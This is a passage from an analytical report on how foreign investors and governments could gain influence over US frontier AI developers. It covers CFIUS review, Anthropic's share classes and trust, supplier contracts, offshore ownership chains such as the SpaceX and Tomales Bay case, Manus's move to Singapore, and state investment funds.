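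Many of the board's decisions, such as the budget and the choice of chief executive, are on CFIUS's list, so on paper the trust has more power over the running of the company than the founders' majority suggests. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says that the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the full extent of the trust's powers.

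A board committee can also check the trust by refusing its choice for the "designated" seat, one of the trust's four, and sending the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The split of board seats gives that reading some support. The trust and the general vote each elect three of the seven directors, so the majority depends on the designated seat. If employees rejected the trust's candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive, one of the founders, break a tie. But the founders cannot trigger an employee vote by themselves, because the committee has to refuse the candidate first. And all seven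 directors may well vote as they think best, regardless of who elected them.

### What each class would give a foreign investor

Anyone can buy Class A shares on the stock exchange, including a foreign state. A foreign fund with a tenth of them would have

0.10 × 49.9 = 4.99 percent of the general vote,

which would change nothing as long as the founders agreed. If most of the founders could not agree on how to vote, their share would follow the split among Class A votes. If all Class A holders voted, the fund would then have

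4.99 + (0.10 × 50.1) = 10 percent.

So a large Class A stake has more influence when the founders are divided. It would also gain influence if fewer than three founders remained in their company for 90 days, because the founders' share would then cease to exist. Even then, a holder of a majority of the Class A shares would elect only three directors.

Buying shares on the market does not give the buyer a board seat or access to research, so by itself it would not be a covered investment. CFIUS also does not treat a purely passive stake of 10 percent or less of the votes as control. A fund that bought the same shares and negotiated regular briefings from Anthropic's researchers could be making a covered investment.

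Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters, give a foreign investor even less control. TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, already holds some. It was among the seven buyers in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Whether its purchase was a covered investment would depend on any other rights it obtained with the shares.

A non-voting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold part of its 14.6 percent stake to a foreign fund, the fund would get votes that Amazon never had. A reviewer who had judged Amazon's stake harmless would therefore have to assess the fund's stake separately.

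No investor can simply buy into the other classes. A foreign government would need the cooperation of most of the founders to direct the founders' share, and of a majority of the trustees to direct the trust. It could in principle get that cooperation, through pressure or bribery for example, but the arrangement would not appear as an investment. CFIUS could learn of it only if it or another agency discovered it.

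Investors had more formal power before the listing. Holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. According to loops, certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, once needed the approval of either that director or 61 percent of the board. If a foreign investor had chosen the director, a court or committee could not have judged the investor's power without that list. The list would have shown whether the investor had only an ordinary protection, such as a veto over changes to its own stock, or a power that pointed to control, such as a veto over the budget.

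### G42 and Cerebras

G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, tried to satisfy CFIUS by giving up its votes in Cerebras, a California company that designs very large AI chips. Cerebras disclosed in September 2024 that it had notified the committee about their relationship. G42 provided more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Reuters reported that US authorities were worried companies in the Middle East could give China access to advanced American AI technology.

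G42 had agreed to pay $335 million for shares in Cerebras, which were at first to carry voting rights. The two companies then changed the agreement to non-voting shares and withdrew their notice to CFIUS, NBC Miami reports, citing the Cerebras prospectus. Cerebras maintained that the purchase no longer needed CFIUS clearance, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*.

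On March 25, 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that the CFIUS review was still holding up Cerebras's listing and that its executives were waiting for the White House to fill key posts. Six days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS.

Switching to non-voting shares removes one source of control, but does not by itself put a deal outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. An investor with no voting rights can still make a covered investment if it receives technical information or a board observer's seat. Cerebras's legal position was therefore sound only if G42 received no such rights. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, and the phrase "all open issues" could mean either that the committee accepted the company's reasoning or that it asked for further conditions.

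The change also did not alter G42's role as a customer. If G42 had stopped buying, Cerebras would have lost more than four-fifths of its revenue. A customer that important could press for early deliveries, technical help or changes to a product, with or without shares. There is no public evidence that G42 did so. The concern about China had even less to do with voting rights, because G42 could get advanced chips by buying them. Export licenses address that risk by limiting where the chips go and who may use them.

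By December 2025, a new filing that Cerebras was preparing no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reuters could not learn why. G42 may have sold its shares, or the purchase may never have gone through. Concern about its stake had already delayed Cerebras's public listing. G42 was still the company's biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025).

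New customers offered a more direct remedy for the dependence. In January 2026 Cerebras announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The same filing shows that after the planned listing, one class of shares with 20 votes each would have about 99.2 percent of the voting power, so holders of ordinary voting shares would have less than 1 percent between them. The company's non-voting shares can convert into voting ones. To assess a foreign holder of ordinary voting or non-voting shares, a reviewer would need to know the class of stock, the conditions for conversion and any side agreements.

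### Loans, supplies, milestones and leases

Contracts can give a business partner influence that its shares do not. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help it pay the rent, according to Zinner. On November 20, 2026, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's Class N stock. Those shares have no general vote, so any influence Broadcom has is more likely to come from the equipment and the financing.

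A lender can attach conditions to a loan, such as a limit on further borrowing, and demand early repayment if the borrower breaks them. CFIUS does not normally treat a foreign loan as an investment, even when the borrower pledges property as security. It may do so if the lender gets rights typical of a shareholder, such as a share of the profits or the power to appoint directors. A foreign lender that sets strict conditions but has no such rights could therefore have considerable influence over a company without a CFIUS review.

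Tying investment to milestones is a milder form of influence. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. This rewards Anthropic for using AMD's products but doesn't give AMD the right to stop it from using a competitor's. Google had similarly offered $20 billion in further financing, subject to conditions.

The private sale in November weakened these ties. AMD paid $2.5 billion and Google about $10 billion at once. Both payments counted toward money they had already promised conditionally, so neither company can now withhold those sums. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, enough to cover its contractual commitments of about $70.7 billion for the twelve months from the end of September.

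Leases and supply contracts bind Anthropic for much longer. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage" (prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg), so it cannot save that money by moving its work to another supplier. Its contracts also set out what happens if rent goes unpaid. A landlord's right to act matters little while a tenant has plenty of cash, but it could become a serious threat in a bad year.

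Contracts can also give an investor information about a company. Selling Anthropic's models through their marketplaces gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to the prospectus. A foreign company in the same position would learn a good deal about the business, but this knowledge would not make its stake a covered investment, because prices are not technical information.

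### Whether dependence amounts to control

Some critics think regulators pay too much attention to votes. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments when she led the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. A broader argument is that a major supplier of computing power is so hard to replace that a developer's managers will avoid decisions that might anger it. The supplier then gets its way on important matters without casting a vote or making a threat. CFIUS's definition of control offers some support for this argument, since it includes control through contracts and power that nobody has used.

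OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is evidence that people without formal authority can prevail over those who have it. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors" (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Most of the directors who had removed him left. Investors had no right to elect or dismiss that board. But the employees revolted at the same time, so it is unclear whether the investors would have succeeded alone.

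The main counterargument comes from Zinner, who argues that a supplier's having contractual rights does not show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. This is a good answer to the claim that Google or Broadcom has already steered the company, but a weaker one to the claim that they could, and CFIUS is concerned with what an investor could do.

A better objection to calling such dependence control is that every supplier can stop supplying under some conditions. If that were enough, a data center's electricity company would control the data center. The 7 percent investor in CFIUS's example has a different kind of right, because it can end the company's significant contracts, including those with other parties, and so make a decision that belongs to the company. A supplier that ends its own contract makes only its own decision, however much that harms the company. It also puts its own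 money at risk. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would risk losing Anthropic's promised payments and the value of a stake worth about $147 billion at the listing price.

It is therefore more useful to ask what a contract lets the other party decide. A clause that lets a foreign lender veto a developer's budget or choice of chief executive gives the lender effective control, and CFIUS's definition of control is broad enough to include this if the lender also invests. A right to collect unpaid rent gives a landlord influence, which grows as the tenant runs short of money or alternatives. In 2024, G42 had an unusual degree of this kind of influence over Cerebras. CFIUS could examine the relationship because G42 was also buying shares. If G42 had remained only a customer, Cerebras's dependence on it would generally have been outside the committee's authority.

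## How investors' identities are hidden

CFIUS can judge an investor's rights only if it knows who the investor is. Foreign money often reaches a US technology company through a chain of other companies and funds. Most people who build such chains have ordinary reasons, so it is hard to pick out the few who want to deceive the authorities.

### From a foreign investor to the share register

Suppose a businessman in Shanghai wants $10 million worth of shares in a private AI developer in California. A common route has three steps:

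1. He sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands, owns all its shares and puts $10 million into it.
2. That company becomes a limited partner in a fund run by an American middleman, who adds its money to that of other investors.
3. The fund buys shares from the developer, or from an employee or early investor who wants to sell. The developer approves the purchase and enters the fund on its share register.

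The register now shows an American fund, and nobody has lied. Each party knows a different part of the story.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The businessman | The fund's accounts and the value of his stake | Anything about the developer that the middleman does not pass on |
| The middleman | The island company's name and address, and what it discloses about its owner | Whether that owner is acting for someone else |
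| The developer | The names of the fund and the middleman | Who the fund's investors are |
| CFIUS | What the parties file, or what its own inquiries turn up | That the stake exists, if nobody files |
| The public | At most a short notice that the fund has raised money | The names of all its investors |

It is partly the developer's choice not to know who the fund's investors are. If it has the right to approve the purchase, it can ask for a list of them first.

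The island company is a shell company, meaning one with no staff or business of its own. People use shells to limit what they can lose, to hold a family's assets in one place or to keep their names out of the press. Foreigners often buy US stock through a Cayman Islands company to save tax, according to the US investigative news outlet ProPublica.

If the middleman's fund holds only this developer's shares, it is a special purpose vehicle (SPV). An SPV lets many people pool their money to buy shares that none of them could buy alone, and the developer doesn't have to deal with each of them. Vested, a platform that sells US investments to people in India, tells customers who want OpenAI shares that they would typically become limited partners in a Delaware SPV. Vested advertises this arrangement openly, and its customers have no evident reason to hide their identities.

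In a layered structure, the businessman's company might invest in a Hong Kong fund, which then invests in the American one. The American middleman sees only the Hong Kong fund's name. Investors accept the extra fees because the first fund can meet a minimum investment that they can't, or because it suits their own country's tax rules.

A nominee is harder to detect than any of these. If the businessman's cousin, a citizen of Singapore, holds the island company's shares for him, even a complete list of owners at every level will show the cousin instead of the businessman. An investigator with enough legal power can trace a shell or a layered fund through its documents, but the cousin's promise to hold the shares for the businessman may be recorded only in a private agreement, or not at all. Nominees also have lawful uses. For example, one holds most listed US shares on behalf of brokers.

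### SpaceX and Tomales Bay Capital

The best-documented example of such a chain involves SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, which now owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX builds spy satellites for the US government. US law does not forbid Chinese investment in military contractors, but the government regulates it heavily.

The evidence comes from a Delaware lawsuit over a deal that collapsed in 2021. Iqbaljit Kahlon runs Tomales Bay Capital, a US firm that bought SpaceX shares, put them into funds and charged investors a fee to join. That year he had the chance to buy more than $500 million of SpaceX stock, and Leo Group, a Shanghai company, sent him $50 million toward the purchase. A Leo executive later testified that during Kahlon's first call with the company, Leo was told it would be best not to disclose SpaceX's name. Leo then mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing, the Chinese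 business press reported it, and SpaceX had Leo's purchase canceled. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, testified that the coverage was "not helpful for our company as a government contractor".

Kahlon testified in December 2024 that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors but found them "acceptable" if they invested through offshore companies. He said they would typically set up "BVI structures or Cayman structures or Hong Kong structures". ProPublica published this testimony in March 2025. In another part of his testimony, which ProPublica got unsealed later that year, Kahlon said that SpaceX "obviously" had Chinese investors and that some were "directly on the cap table". Investors on the cap table own SpaceX shares themselves, which is a closer relationship than the first statement describes. Kahlon did not name these investors or say how much they held.

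Johnsen's account differs in emphasis. He testified that SpaceX had no formal policy on investors from hostile countries, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy", and that he asked fund managers to avoid investors from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. In the public part of his testimony, nobody asked him whether an offshore company made Chinese money acceptable. Kahlon was a party to the lawsuit, so he had a stake in the outcome. But Johnsen also said that he had discussed Chinese ownership with Kahlon and trusted him to bring in only investors that SpaceX approved of.

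Investors usually choose an offshore route for their own benefit, so outside experts were struck that SpaceX seemed to want it. ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other specialists about the practice. Twelve had never heard of a US company requiring an offshore route and could think of no purpose except to conceal Chinese ownership. The other had heard of companies doing it for that reason. Their answers do not establish from whom the ownership was meant to be concealed. Some of the experts suggested that SpaceX might be hiding larger Chinese ties from regulators, or might only want to spare lawful investments from scrutiny by journalists and Congress. Johnsen's complaint about press coverage fits the second explanation, though Kahlon also testified that executives feared trouble with national security regulators.

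In June 2026, after the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in its favor, ProPublica published details from Tomales Bay's list of investors. At least a dozen had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. They had invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, even $40 million would have bought only about 0.12 percent of the company. Some of the funds may also have held other companies' shares.

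One investor, an entity owned by David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi, put $15 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020. MPCi has backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors, including two satellite companies that the United States later sanctioned. The firm responded that Su is a citizen and resident of Singapore and "has not received any nonpublic information of SpaceX", but a 2024 profile reported that he had spent nearly all his time in China for two decades. ProPublica found no evidence that he did anything improper. Su's case also illustrates the limits of the addresses on investor lists, since a person's address, citizenship and actual home may be in three different countries.

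The list names some shell companies without identifying their owners. HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company, invested roughly $10 million in 2020. The venture capitalist Roman Sobachevskiy signed its incorporation papers but did not answer when ProPublica asked whose money it was. The US Treasury had fined another company he co-owned for managing a sanctioned Russian oligarch's investment. Nobody has accused Sobachevskiy personally of wrongdoing, and a Tomales Bay spokesperson denied that the oligarch had any involvement in the SpaceX investment. HAL9001's owners may all be American, but a search for foreign addresses would miss the company even if they were not, because it is registered in Delaware.

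Some investors also had links to Qatar. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, invested about $48 million from 2017 through 2020. Kahlon told Johnsen in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the documents do not show whether the family's money went into SpaceX. A Cayman company with an address in Doha invested about $10 million more.

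Tomales Bay's lawyer, Ryan Stonerock, denied that the list was evidence of a security problem. He said the "vast majority, if not all" of the investors were not citizens of Russia, China or any other foreign adversary, that none were agents of such a country, and that some with mailing addresses in China or Russia did not live there. He added that all were passive limited partners who received only fund accounts with quarterly valuations.

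However, according to the minutes of a 2021 meeting, Kahlon promised Leo Group quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with its chief financial officer. SpaceX canceled Leo's purchase, so the minutes are evidence of what Kahlon offered, not of what any investor received. No public evidence shows that a Chinese or Russian investor obtained SpaceX's secrets through these funds.

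There is no proof that anyone broke the law, since small passive stakes are generally outside CFIUS's authority and companies seldom have to report them. Experts told ProPublica that officials regularly ask companies to add up all their Chinese investments. Offshore companies make that total harder to calculate, because a Cayman fund with a Chinese owner looks much like one with a Brazilian owner. In February 2026, Senators Warren and Kim warned the defense secretary in *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX* (2026) that SpaceX's ties to Chinese investors could threaten national security.

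SpaceX was much stricter when it went public in June 2026. It barred investors in China and Hong Kong from buying shares in the offering, citing "regulatory and compliance risks", according to a Bloomberg report cited by ProPublica. The ban did not undo earlier purchases.

All the investments on the list predate SpaceX's ownership of xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, so these investors were buying into a rocket company. By the time it listed, SpaceX (2026) was telling investors that its products included "a truth-seeking AI system". Anyone who still held an interest in one of the funds when SpaceX bought xAI became an indirect part-owner of a frontier developer without making a new investment. Checking investors only when they buy would miss this kind of change.

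### Canyon Bridge and Lattice Semiconductor

The identities of SpaceX's investors became public through a lawsuit. In an earlier case, reporters used public records to discover within a month that the Chinese government was behind an American fund.

On November 3, 2016, Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company that makes programmable chips, announced that Canyon Bridge Capital Partners would buy it for $1.3 billion. Canyon Bridge was a new private equity firm headquartered in Silicon Valley. US nationals managed it, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2017). One founder, Benjamin Chow, had held senior posts at a fund manager sponsored by Chinese state companies, according to AVCJ's *Trump blocks sale of Lattice Semiconductor to Chinese GP*.

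Reuters traced Canyon Bridge's money through a chain of owners in an article published by Fortune as *Chinese Government Money Helped Canyon Bridge Acquire U.S. Chip Maker* (2016). An SEC filing by the chip maker, Lattice, named Canyon Bridge's only investor, a unit of China Venture Capital Fund. China Reform Holdings listed that fund on its website as one of its own units. Filings in China's corporate register showed that the only shareholder in China Reform Holdings was the State Council, the top decision-making body of the Chinese government. Reuters also found that China Reform Holdings had an indirect stake in the investment manager of the state company that builds China's rockets and strategic missiles.

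The deal was less secretive than later accounts suggest. Reuters' first report on it, *Lattice Semi to be bought by China-backed Canyon Bridge* (Baker, 2016), described the buyer as having Chinese funding. Canyon Bridge's lawyers also said publicly that most of the money came from the China Reform Fund, and Reuters later added the link to the central government and the space program. Yet *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), a submission to the Treasury from a Washington think tank, says Beijing used corporate opacity "to secretly fund" the bid with money of unknown origin.

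Lawmakers raised concerns about the discovery, and Canyon Bridge submitted the deal to CFIUS three times while trying to persuade it that the Chinese state would not influence Lattice, according to China Economic Review's *China-backed fund in third bid for US chip deal approval*. The two companies reportedly offered conditions to reduce the risk, but the government did not accept them. President Trump blocked the purchase on September 13, 2017. The White House cited the Chinese government's role, the possible transfer of intellectual property, the security of the chip supply chain and the US government's own use of Lattice products. *CFIUS* (Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig, 2017) notes that this was only the fourth deal a president had blocked under the CFIUS law.

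Swift and Soh argue that an adversary can evade CFIUS altogether by hiding behind a company registered in the United States. They say Canyon Bridge first planned to rely on its American registration to avoid a review, until Lattice and its lawyers persuaded it to file. Canyon Bridge's decision to file weakens their broader claim. CFIUS's authority depends on who controls the buyer, so American registration does not exempt a foreign-controlled fund, though it can keep officials from realizing there is a deal to review.

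Reuters had two advantages that a reporter studying an AI developer may lack. Lattice was publicly traded, so it had to file documents about the takeover, and Canyon Bridge was buying the whole company. If a similar fund bought 2 percent of a private developer, public documents would probably not name the fund's investor.

### Unauthorized sales of OpenAI and Anthropic shares

OpenAI and Anthropic control transfers of their shares, and both have tried to extend that control to indirect sales, in which someone buys an interest in a fund that holds the shares.

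In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that nobody could transfer its shares "directly or indirectly" without its written consent. It listed several unauthorized ways of selling exposure to the company, including interests in SPVs, digital tokens and forward contracts, and said that buyers might get something worthless. It acknowledged that not every offer of this kind is a problem, so it did not rule out SPVs entirely. The trading app Robinhood had recently promoted "OpenAI tokens" to European customers, and eWEEK quotes OpenAI's reply that the tokens "are not OpenAI equity".

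Anthropic took a stricter position while it was still a private company, publishing a notice that it did not permit SPVs to acquire its stock and that any transfer to one was void (Anthropic, 2026). Under the notice, any sale of "any interest in Anthropic stock" without the board's approval was also void. By May the notice named eight trading platforms, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Two of them, Forge and Hiive, replied that they handled only transfers the company had approved. Quartz (2026) reports that another, Sydecar, described its role as administrative and said the people running each deal had to confirm they had consent. A later version of the notice names only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, and states that removing a name does not mean approval.

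Such rules are difficult to enforce. In a forward contract, for example, an employee who owns shares takes a buyer's money now and promises to hand over the shares, or their value, later. Meanwhile, the employee stays on the share register, so the company sees no transfer and the buyer has only the employee's promise. Axios calls agreements between SPVs and authorized shareholders "nearly impossible for issuers to police", and in May it expected little enforcement from Anthropic because a legal fight could have delayed the company's listing. Some SPVs that claimed to hold Anthropic shares had even filed notices with the SEC.

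Some SPVs' claims may have been true. The newsletter OnlyCFO reports that SPVs apparently bought many Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If so, some SPVs may have acquired shares lawfully despite the ban. OnlyCFO complains that the company's notice does not acknowledge these purchases.

These sales are more dangerous to buyers than to national security. The holder of a forward contract or a token gets no vote at the developer, no board seat and no briefings. A foreign government that wanted any of those things would do better to invest through a fund the company had approved. Anthropic's ban on SPVs did not prevent this, because ordinary venture capital funds, which have limited partners of their own, also held its shares.

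### Companies that leave China

A company can also change how foreign it appears by moving its registration to another country. Some founders of Chinese technology companies have moved to Singapore, where they may find it easier to raise American money and win American customers. This is legal, and a company that announces its move conceals nothing. But critics suspect that Chinese owners or officials sometimes keep control after the move.

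Eli Clemens makes a related accusation in *How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF. He cites a 2017 report in which China's commerce ministry advised companies abroad to "downplay the company's home-country identity". His three case studies are manufacturers operating in the United States that make aircraft engines, lifting platforms and batteries. None of them develops AI or has moved to Singapore.

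The cases are better evidence that companies hid their ties from customers than from the government. The engine maker displays an eagle in red, white and blue, although a Chinese state aerospace company bought it in 2011. The lifting-platform maker's history page does not mention its Chinese parent. But CFIUS reviewed and cleared both purchases, so US officials knew who the buyers were. The battery maker acknowledges that it moved to China, though Clemens argues that it leaves out the state's role. He expects future investors to use subtler methods, including loans and layered venture funds. This forecast is plausible, but his three cases do not test it.

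Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces its history. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 reportedly built the early version. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. A Cayman holding company may have sat above it, though public records do not confirm this. In spring 2025 the US venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. Osawa's *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* reports that Manus's leaders discussed moving their headquarters abroad, apparently so that the company's Chinese roots would not limit its US business. Li's *Manus AI flees China for Singapore following US$75 million Benchmark round* reports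 that by mid-2025 Manus had moved to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Although the deal was formally between an American company and a Singaporean one, China prohibited it on April 27, 2026, and ordered the parties to reverse it.

The published decision refers only to the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", without naming a company or giving reasons. The Chambers analysis infers from this wording that officials focused on the technology and team, which had begun in China, rather than on the Singapore company. Chinese law covers foreign investments made "directly or indirectly" within the country, which could be the legal basis for applying it to this acquisition. This is a lawyer's reconstruction, and Chinese officials have not confirmed it.

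China also had leverage over the two founders, who went to Beijing in March to meet regulators. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the authorities then barred them from leaving the country. According to Chambers, the *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance, not a formal ban, and China's commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

The order worked. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August a group of former investors bought the company back for $2 billion. A person close to Manus told Caixin that Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, and that the Chinese technology company Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder (*Manus Cuts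 Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). Manus's parent company then raised more than $500 million in October. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) also cites a June report that Manus was considering incorporating a joint venture in China to prepare for a listing in Hong Kong.

Manus's registered address was a poor guide to who could decide its future, although the company had never hidden its origins and this was not a case of concealed ownership. Before its sale, Manus had an American firm as its largest shareholder and a headquarters in Singapore, yet the Chinese government could still overturn the deal. *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, in International Business Times UK, quotes Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, on the lesson for founders: "if you start in China, you stay in China."

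The United States has also looked beyond where a company is formally based. TikTok separated its international business from its Chinese one and planned to keep American data in the United States, but the US government still forced its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to cut its stake in the US business to 19.9 percent, as the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) recounts. Officials could point to TikTok's Chinese parent company, but a complete and accurate list of Manus's shareholders would not have revealed China's power to stop the sale, because that power did not come from owning shares.

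## Government investment funds as shareholders of AI developers

Several governments openly own shares in frontier AI developers through investment funds that the developers name in their own press releases. But the funds seldom disclose how much they invested, who approved the purchase or what rights came with the shares. A reviewer would need all three to judge whether a stake gives a government any influence.

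### Which funds have invested

Anthropic has the longest public list of state investors. Between September 2025 and May 2026, it raised $13 billion in its Series F round, $30 billion in Series G and $65 billion in Series H. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, invested in all three. It called its Series F investment "significant" and led Series G alongside the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). In its Series H announcement, Anthropic named GIC as one of six co-leaders and listed MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek, Singapore's other state fund, as "significant investors" (Anthropic, 2026). MGX had also invested in Series G, according to Institutional Investor.

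The Qatar Investment Authority's (QIA) investments in Anthropic are harder to trace. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in Series F. Darasha reports that QIA also joined Series G and Series H, but Anthropic's published list of Series H investors does not include it. A government can evidently invest in a round without appearing in the announcement. QIA may have bought too little to count as significant, or may have preferred to stay off the list.

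Only the totals of these rounds are public, but they set a rough limit on what any one fund could own. All the buyers in Series F together got about 7.1 percent of Anthropic ($13 billion of $183 billion), those in Series G about 7.9 percent and those in Series H about 6.7 percent. Suppose one fund bought a tenth of every round. Each later round would shrink its earlier purchases, so after Series H it would own

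(0.71 × 0.921 × 0.933) + (0.79 × 0.933) + 0.67 = about 2 percent.

A co-leader may have bought more than a tenth, and a fund far down the list probably bought much less. When Anthropic went public, its prospectus had to name holders of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, so it could normally leave out a fund with 2 percent of the company.

MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and co-led part of its $122 billion financing in spring 2026. Bloomberg put the combined investment of MGX, Coatue and the venture firm Thrive at $10 billion. That would buy the three about 1.2 percent of OpenAI in total. MGX's portion is not public.

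Gulf states invested in xAI before SpaceX bought it. xAI named QIA and MGX among the investors in its $6 billion round of December 2024 and its $20 billion round of January 2026. The Saudi state invested less directly, through its Public Investment Fund (PIF). PIF owns the AI company Humain, which announced in February 2026 that it had put $3 billion into the January round. PIF also owns about 17 percent of Kingdom Holding, which is controlled by Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and had backed xAI since 2024. When SpaceX took over xAI in February, Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. The merger valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, so $3 billion was equal to roughly 0.25 percent of that.

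| State investor | Developer | Rounds or purchases | Total raised from all investors | The investor's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026, May 2026 | $13 billion, $30 billion, $65 billion | Only the totals are public |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Only the total is public |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026, May 2026 | $13 billion, $30 billion, $65 billion | Only the totals are public |
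| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | February 2026, May 2026 | $30 billion, $65 billion | Only the totals are public |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | March 2024, bought from FTX | $884 million | About $500 million |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | October 2024, spring 2026 | $6.6 billion, $122 billion | Only the totals are public |
| QIA (Qatar) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | December 2024, January 2026 | $6 billion, $20 billion | Only the totals are public |
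| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | December 2024, January 2026 | $6 billion, $20 billion | Only the totals are public |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | January 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion |

The table covers direct purchases, so it leaves out any interest that state funds hold as limited partners in venture firms.

### Who directs the funds

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's prime minister, chairs both PIF and Humain. QIA reports to a state economic council that Qatar's emir heads. However, professional managers choose most of PIF's and QIA's investments.

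In Abu Dhabi, much of the authority belongs to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He is the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and in 2023 he took charge of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a fund of about $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's crypto venture, WSJ says*. He also chairs the AI company G42. Bloomberg Law's *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties* (2023) also listed the state fund ADQ and the investment firm Royal Group as parts of his business empire.

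Published accounts disagree about Tahnoon's relationship to MGX, the fund with stakes in all three developers. *State of WLFI* (2026), from the newsletter WLFireside, describes him as its chairman. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Crypto Project Gets $100 Million From UAE Based Fund* (2025) describes MGX as a firm "established by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund". *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's banking committee, goes further and calls MGX "owned and controlled" by Tahnoon. A chairman need not own any of a fund, and a state fund's profits belong to the state. If Tahnoon owned MGX personally, its stakes in AI developers would be a royal's private investments. MGX's origins fit better with a state-founded firm that he chairs, since the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and G42 set it up together in 2024.

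Singapore's funds also have close political ties, at least on paper. The finance ministry owns Temasek, and a former prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, chaired GIC in 2025. In the version of Anthropic's announcement that GIC republished, GIC describes itself as a "disciplined" long-term investor whose task is to secure the country's financial future.

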